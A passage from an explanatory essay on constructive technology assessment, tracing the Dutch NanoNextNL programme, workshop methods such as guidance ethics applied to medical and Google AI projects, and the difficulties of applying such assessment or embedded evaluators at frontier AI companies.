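NanoNed's successor, NanoNextNL, was much larger. According to NWO-I's *NanoNextNL gets the go-ahead* (2011), the Dutch government formally released €125 million of the programme's €250 million total budget in March 2011. More than a hundred companies, universities, research institutes and medical centres took part, and the programme ended in 2016. Harro van Lente, who had helped to supervise van Merkerk, took over from Rip in directing technology assessment.

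The pressure to include assessment now came from parliament, which asked for 15 per cent of the budget to go to research on risks and impacts, according to *Risk Analysis and Technology Assessment in Support of Technology Development* (van Wezel, van Lente and colleagues, 2018). That would be €37.5 million, far more than Reinhoudt's million, but the two sums are not comparable because NanoNextNL combined technology assessment with risk analysis. Two of the three programmes in this combined area studied the dangers of nanomaterials to human health and the environment.

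NanoNextNL kept the research into how nanotechnology and society affect each other, and also tried to get nanotechnologists to do some of the assessment themselves. Eighty-three people took a two-day course. Of the 225 doctoral students in the programme, 56 had to include a section on risk analysis or technology assessment in their thesis. Many students were very interested. They said that friends and relatives often asked them about the effects of their work, but that their university departments seldom discussed the subject.

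The results were uneven. Many students wrote only a short reflection on the subject, and just ten had taken up the offer of individual coaching by the time of the report. A few did more, including one who used technology assessment to identify suitable applications for an optical sensor and another who studied how well water treatment removes fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. In a survey one to three years after the course, 78 per cent of respondents said they knew what this kind of assessment involved and how to apply it in their research. This figure is based on self-ratings and does not show how many had applied it.

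Developers also received the "Safety and Society Check", sixteen questions that NanoNextNL used when examining business cases. Ten are about risk, including whether the product is safer than existing ones and whether material could escape during production, use or disposal. The other six cover who else has a stake in the product, how it would change their responsibilities and what society would miss if it never reached the market. The check is quick, and van Wezel and colleagues found that innovators often already had information useful for judging risks. But a developer can answer every question alone, whereas in a CTA workshop someone from a campaign group or regulator could have disputed the answers.

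The closest successor to the workshops was the "societal incubator", a protected setting in which developers, regulators and civil society groups would explore an uncertain product together. Its designers wanted to prevent the waiting games that te Kulve and Parandian had described. Participants in early trials liked the idea, and van Wezel and colleagues think it might raise the success rate of new products. That is a reasonable aim for a business incubator, but a constructive assessment should sometimes conclude that a product should fail.

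Van Wezel and colleagues are enthusiastic about the programme overall, and they too were insiders. NanoNextNL funded their work, and one of its staff supplied the survey results. But they acknowledge that full integration of assessment into the research was "still to be reached". They recommend writing assessment into agreements and research proposals from the start, and observe that pressure to publish in highly cited journals doesn't always encourage work across disciplines.

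The student who assessed the optical sensor also concluded that such an assessment takes a lot of time and is most useful early in a project. NanoNextNL was slow to provide help with these assessments. The University of Twente's *CTA Toolbox* project, which aimed to show technical scientists which assessment methods they could realistically use, did not begin until February 2015, when the programme had less than two years left.

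## How the approach has been proposed and tried for AI

Scholars who want AI developers to learn from nanotechnology have rarely proposed CTA itself. Two proposals, from 2021 and 2023, and three workshop studies published in 2026 resemble CTA but don't use the name. An ethical version of CTA published in 2015 does use the name, but its examples come from remote health care.

### What AI was supposed to learn

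*Good governance as a response to discontents* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49 AI policy documents that governments, consultancies and other organisations published between 2016 and 2018. Almost all called for ethical and legal rules, but their writers much preferred codes of ethics to regulation, which they often feared would hold back innovation.

Ulnicane and colleagues think people discussing AI have been repeating old debates and ignoring lessons from earlier technologies. They recommend involving civil society alongside government and industry, cooperating across borders, and judging technology policy by more than economic growth. They also recommend responsible innovation, a later family of approaches that asks innovators to anticipate effects, include others and respond to what they learn. Responsible innovation builds partly on technology assessment, and Rip would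 recognise some of its techniques, such as placing social scientists in laboratories. But they never mention CTA, and they mention nanotechnology only as one of several fields where people have tried responsible innovation. They also warn that business interests are usually better organised and funded than others, so a forum meant for everyone can end up serving business.

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley compare AI with nanotechnology more directly. Summarising their 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology* for The Conversation, they point out that nanotechnology once caused much the same worries as AI, about jobs and even about human survival, with some people fearing that self-replicating machines would turn everything on Earth into "gray goo". Maynard co-chaired a US government working group on nanotechnology's risks to health and the environment. He and Dudley think nanotechnology prospered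 because its promoters consulted widely, including people who knew little about it. AI policy seemed to them far more closed, since the White House was mostly consulting the heads of AI companies and Senate hearings relied mainly on technical experts.

Maynard and Dudley want early and frequent engagement. CTA would provide this, but so would a public consultation or a standards committee. Maynard and Dudley also don't show that engagement caused nanotechnology's success, and the Dutch workshops had little visible effect on products.

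### Ethics without a checklist

CTA practitioners have seldom dealt with ethics directly. Other scholars tried to fill this gap with fixed checklists of ethical issues for assessing new technologies. In *Beyond checklists* (2015), Asle Kiran, Nelly Oudshoorn and Peter-Paul Verbeek object that such checklists cover only harms, treat all technologies and users alike, and assume that moral standards stay the same while technology changes.

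The examples come from telecare, in which nurses and doctors look after patients at a distance. A nurse who can't see a patient is less likely to make hasty judgements based on age or ethnicity, a benefit that would not appear in a list of possible harms. Telecare can also change what people expect of good care, so an assessor who applies the old standard may misjudge it. Some effects depend on small details of daily life. For example, some heart patients would not use a portable monitor at work or on public transport because they feared its beeps would reveal their illness.

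In ethical CTA, assessors do the ethical work during development, alongside design. The approach has four principles. Assessors should study how a technology shapes the daily lives and moral habits of its users. They should accompany the technology while people design, introduce and use it, because nobody can judge it from a neutral outside position. They should pay as much attention to how people fit it into their lives as to how engineers design it. And they should examine how people take responsibility for how the technology shapes them, including people who refuse it or use only part of it. The results can inform CTA workshops, where designers would meet users and non-users.

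Inviting non-users goes further than what te Kulve and Rip did for food packaging. It is less clear what ethical CTA offers someone who wants to stop a technology. Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek ask how a technology could play a desirable role in society rather than seeking a yes-or-no verdict on it. If moral standards change along with technology, people may come to accept something merely because they are used to it, and this approach gives an ethicist few grounds to object.

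### Guidance ethics

Verbeek later helped turn similar ideas into a workshop method called guidance ethics, working with Daniël Tijink of ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society. The method focuses on how to develop and use a technology well, not whether to permit it. *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek* (Verbeek and Tijink, 2019) divides the method into three stages.

In the first stage, participants learn what the technology does and where people will use it. One of Verbeek and Tijink's cases is software that University Medical Center Utrecht developed to predict whether a psychiatric patient would become aggressive, for example within thirty days. It used anonymised clinical notes and predicted slightly better than the questionnaires that staff already filled in.

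In the second stage, participants list the people the software could affect, its good and bad effects, and the values at stake. A patient who feels watched, for instance, may be worried about autonomy or privacy. In the third stage, they consider options for action, which can concern the technology, its surroundings or its users. For the psychiatric software, one design option was to hide the prediction until the psychiatrist had entered their own assessment. The hospital could also give patients a way to have a prediction disregarded if they thought it was wrong, and train staff to explain how they used the software. These options are far more specific than most AI principles, and a hospital could adopt them without waiting for a law.

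Verbeek and Tijink suggest inviting ten to thirty people. Like CTA practitioners, they prefer participants with the power to act. Interviews and a literature review beforehand are optional, and the method does not require fieldwork or scenarios. The method also tends to start later than CTA, because participants need a specific application to discuss. In the psychiatric case, researchers had already tested the software at two institutions, and the department was ready to use it.

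Another case shows how much the outcome depends on who frames the question. Facebook belonged to the working group that developed the method, along with IBM, Microsoft, several ministries and the national police, and it contributed its news feed as a case. The feed ranked posts partly by engagement, and Verbeek and Tijink note that giving people what they want can push sensational stories up the list. The options they give include removing fake accounts, ranking false news lower and teaching users to recognise it, but not ending the use of engagement to rank posts. Verbeek and Tijink say a group can still conclude that it is better not to use a technology, but a company is unlikely to bring its main product to a workshop to seek that conclusion.

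Guidance ethics appears to have developed from ethical CTA. Both replace "yes or no" with "how", both speak of accompanying a technology, and Verbeek worked on both. But he and Tijink never mention CTA, and the origins they claim are philosophical. ECP's *Guidance ethics approach* traces the method to Verbeek's mediation theory, according to which technologies shape how people live and organise their societies. *Postphenomenology and Ethics*, a chapter by Verbeek, traces it to post-phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies how particular technologies shape people's relations with the world. CTA came from research on innovation, which may explain why its practitioners spend much more time on funders, competitors and regulators.

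### Patient records and kidney damage

*The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on two three-hour guidance-ethics workshops for LEAPfROG, a Dutch project that uses medical records to make medication safer. Seventeen people attended the first workshop and thirteen the second, with some attending both. They included patients, doctors, pharmacists, data protection officers and AI engineers. The first group discussed reusing patient records in general. The researchers then reviewed 25 publications on the ethics of using such records for AI. After that, the second group discussed one of LEAPfROG's AI models, which is meant to help doctors work out whether a drug caused a patient's kidney injury.

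The participants knew things about the records that an engineer could easily miss. Doctors may write little or nothing about a side effect that everybody expects. A general practitioner said that recording side effects alone could take half an hour, and a patient mentioned a doctor who still preferred pen and paper. A model trained on such records could treat an unrecorded side effect as one that never occurred. Doctors may also knowingly put a patient's kidneys at risk, for example by giving an antibiotic that could save someone with sepsis. Participants also suggested linking the model's results to clinical guidelines and scientific literature, so that doctors could judge what the results meant for a particular patient.

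This is a good example of broadening design, and it was well timed, because the organisers held the workshops at set stages of the project with AI developers present. In other respects it was much less than a full CTA exercise. Maris and colleagues report no fieldwork beforehand, and nobody wrote scenarios of how hospitals, insurers and software suppliers might respond to one another. Participants could correct the workshop reports, although the researchers acknowledge that patients were underrepresented. The recommendations are sensible, but the researchers did not measure their effect, which they considered outside the study's scope, so the study can't show whether LEAPfROG's engineers built a different model because of them.

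### Radiology in 2040

*Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions* (Schilder, 2026) describes a workshop on AI in medical imaging, held in Utrecht in June 2024, that drew on responsible innovation. Seventeen people, including radiologists, laboratory technicians, patient representatives, company employees and a research funder, spent three hours discussing moral and economic questions and writing their own scenarios for 2040. In one scenario, AI acts as a "copilot" that suggests diagnoses to a radiologist. In another, AI screens healthy people for disease on a bus that tours the country or in a shopping mall clinic. In the last, AI predicts who will develop Alzheimer's disease.

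The mixed groups brought out disagreements, for example over regulation. An industry employee said it could be burdensome, while a patient representative might not share any data without strict rules. Some participants wanted hospital staff to test the software after installation, because a supplier that checks its own product has a conflict of interest. The groups also asked whether more scanning was a good idea, and one participant said that not scanning was the most sustainable option.

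The organisers asked participants to imagine that hospitals had already adopted AI, so that practical obstacles would not distract them. CTA scenarios focus more on adoption itself. Te Kulve's food-packaging scenarios, for example, were mostly about whether and how it would happen. By starting after adoption, the Utrecht groups skipped the years in which hospitals, suppliers and insurers will decide whether and how to adopt AI, which is also when an assessment could influence those decisions. The Alzheimer's scenario comes close to what Nordmann and Rip called speculative ethics, since participants discussed whether an authority might make people move into care homes based on a prediction that nobody can yet make reliably.

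The same group worried that insurers would demand the predictions and charge people more. The fear is reasonable, but no insurer attended, although the organisers had tried to find one. Their absence matters because van Merkerk's transcripts showed how readily people elaborate on the motives of an absent party, and because insurers help decide whether hospitals can afford the software. The researchers searched the literature before the workshop and sent participants a report to comment on afterwards. Schilder reports no changes in anyone's plans, so the study is more useful as a record of what people expected than as evidence that such a workshop can change what they do.

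### Seventy workshops at Google

*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 70 workshops that the researchers ran with engineering teams at Google between 2019 and 2025. Six of the seven researchers were current or former Google employees. Their method, Moral Imagination, aims to help engineers look beyond technical excellence through structured discussion and "technomoral" scenarios, which are stories about the moral questions a technology could raise.

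Lange and colleagues identify 24 ways in which such workshops fail, under five headings: relevance, authority, inclusivity, agency and alignment. Engineers may think that the ethical discussion has nothing to do with their work, or that the facilitators don't understand the technology. Junior staff may keep quiet, so the group agrees too easily. Engineers may feel that management has imposed the exercise on them, or see it as hostile. Lange and colleagues argue that all these failures damage "epistemic trust", the engineers' belief that the workshop and its facilitators deserve to be taken seriously. They also cite earlier research in which engineers passed ethical concerns on to managers or the legal system, which suggests that Rip and Schot's division between promotion and control exists inside companies too.

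It is much harder to tell what the workshops changed. Teams volunteered for them, so the engineers may have been unusually receptive. Lange and colleagues had no formal measures of outcomes, and they present their list of failures as hypotheses for others to test. The list is worth reading because it draws on seven years of experience, especially for anyone planning a workshop with engineers, but readers can't learn from it whether the workshops changed any Google product.

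Alignment is the most debatable of the five headings. One sign of alignment is that engineers see ethical reflection as supporting their work, but a team that has just heard good reasons to abandon its product might not see it that way. Lange and colleagues partly address this by asking facilitators to make differences over goals explicit.

This study's participants had more direct control over a product than those in the other two. The facilitators had also spent years inside the company, which resembles insertion, although most were staff, not visitors. But the workshops were for engineering teams, whereas a CTA workshop would have included customers, regulators or campaigners who could contradict them.

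### What is different at frontier AI companies

CTA would be harder at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, than at NanoNed, partly because of how they are funded. Public funding gave NanoNed a reason to pay for assessment. Frontier companies depend mainly on investors and customers, so a government has no grant to which it can attach a demand for assessment and would have to pass a law or persuade them instead. As early as 2017, the European Economic and Social Committee wrote in an opinion, quoted by Ulnicane and colleagues, that the vast majority of AI development was in the hands of five large technology companies.

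CTA is also slow, and Robinson's fieldwork alone took years. The Utrecht radiology workshop involved no fieldwork, but its results were not published until 2026, and AI companies had released several generations of models by then. An analyst could share findings privately long before publishing them, but fieldwork would be harder to speed up. AI developers may no longer be able to change course by the time the analyst has finished mapping the field.

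Secrecy was already a problem in te Kulve's study of packaging firms, but he could learn a good deal at industry conferences. Some of the most important decisions at a frontier company, however, concern models that it has not released or even announced. The company would probably require a visiting social scientist to sign a confidentiality agreement. The visitor could then talk to the engineers but could not use those conversations to write a scenario for regulators and campaign groups, which is the main reason for the fieldwork.

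The hardest problem may be that a frontier model has no single purpose. Brundage (2019), in the Arizona State University dissertation *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that people had made less progress in understanding AI's governance than in the technology itself. Erik Fisher, who had placed social scientists in laboratories, sat on the dissertation committee, so at least some people who worked on these methods for nanotechnology were thinking about AI before the current generation of models existed.

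Rafols and colleagues showed how quickly the uses of a nanomaterial can multiply, but a material still has to pass through several companies before it reaches a household. Millions of people can use a new language model on the day of its release, to write software, ask about an illness or do their homework, and no workshop could include everyone with a stake in those uses. Verbeek and Tijink deal with this by discussing a specific application rather than AI in general. Their ideal subject is something like feeding robots in a home for disabled people, which is narrower than robotics but broader than one particular machine.

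The studies by Maris and colleagues and by Schilder also focused on particular uses of AI in hospitals. Focusing on a particular use makes the discussion much better, but it leaves out decisions that a company makes when it trains a general model, such as which requests the model should refuse. A hospital that builds on the model inherits those decisions, and its staff may have no influence over them even if they hold an excellent workshop about their own software.

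### Visitors and evaluators

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier laboratories. His proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the publication Transformer in December 2026, the draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Neither proposal had become law.

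A CTA analyst needs an invitation. The scientists in Robinson's network could have stopped talking to him at any time, and he had no power to make them change anything. An evaluator with a legal right of entry could examine an unreleased model without the company's consent, and a regulator could act on the results. Legal access is clearly better than insertion for getting past secrecy.

But the evaluator's job would differ from a CTA analyst's. Evaluators would presumably test whether a model is dangerous, which is a form of control, even if it happens much earlier than usual. A CTA analyst hopes that developers will start to ask for themselves who will use a technology and who will object. Lange and colleagues' experience suggests that engineers may be less open with somebody they see as an adversary. Their paper also cites studies, some by Fisher and his collaborators, in which social scientists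 working alongside researchers recorded changes in what the researchers considered and did. Those social scientists had no power to stop the work, which may have been one reason people talked to them.

One person could hardly be both evaluator and analyst, because engineers would have good reason to be careful what they told an analyst who might report it to the government. A company could admit an analyst as well as the evaluators, but no law would require it to, and its reasons might be no better than those of the nanoscientists who wanted protection from public criticism. Evaluators also would not give patients, teachers or campaign groups a say in what the company builds, so somebody would still have to invite those groups.
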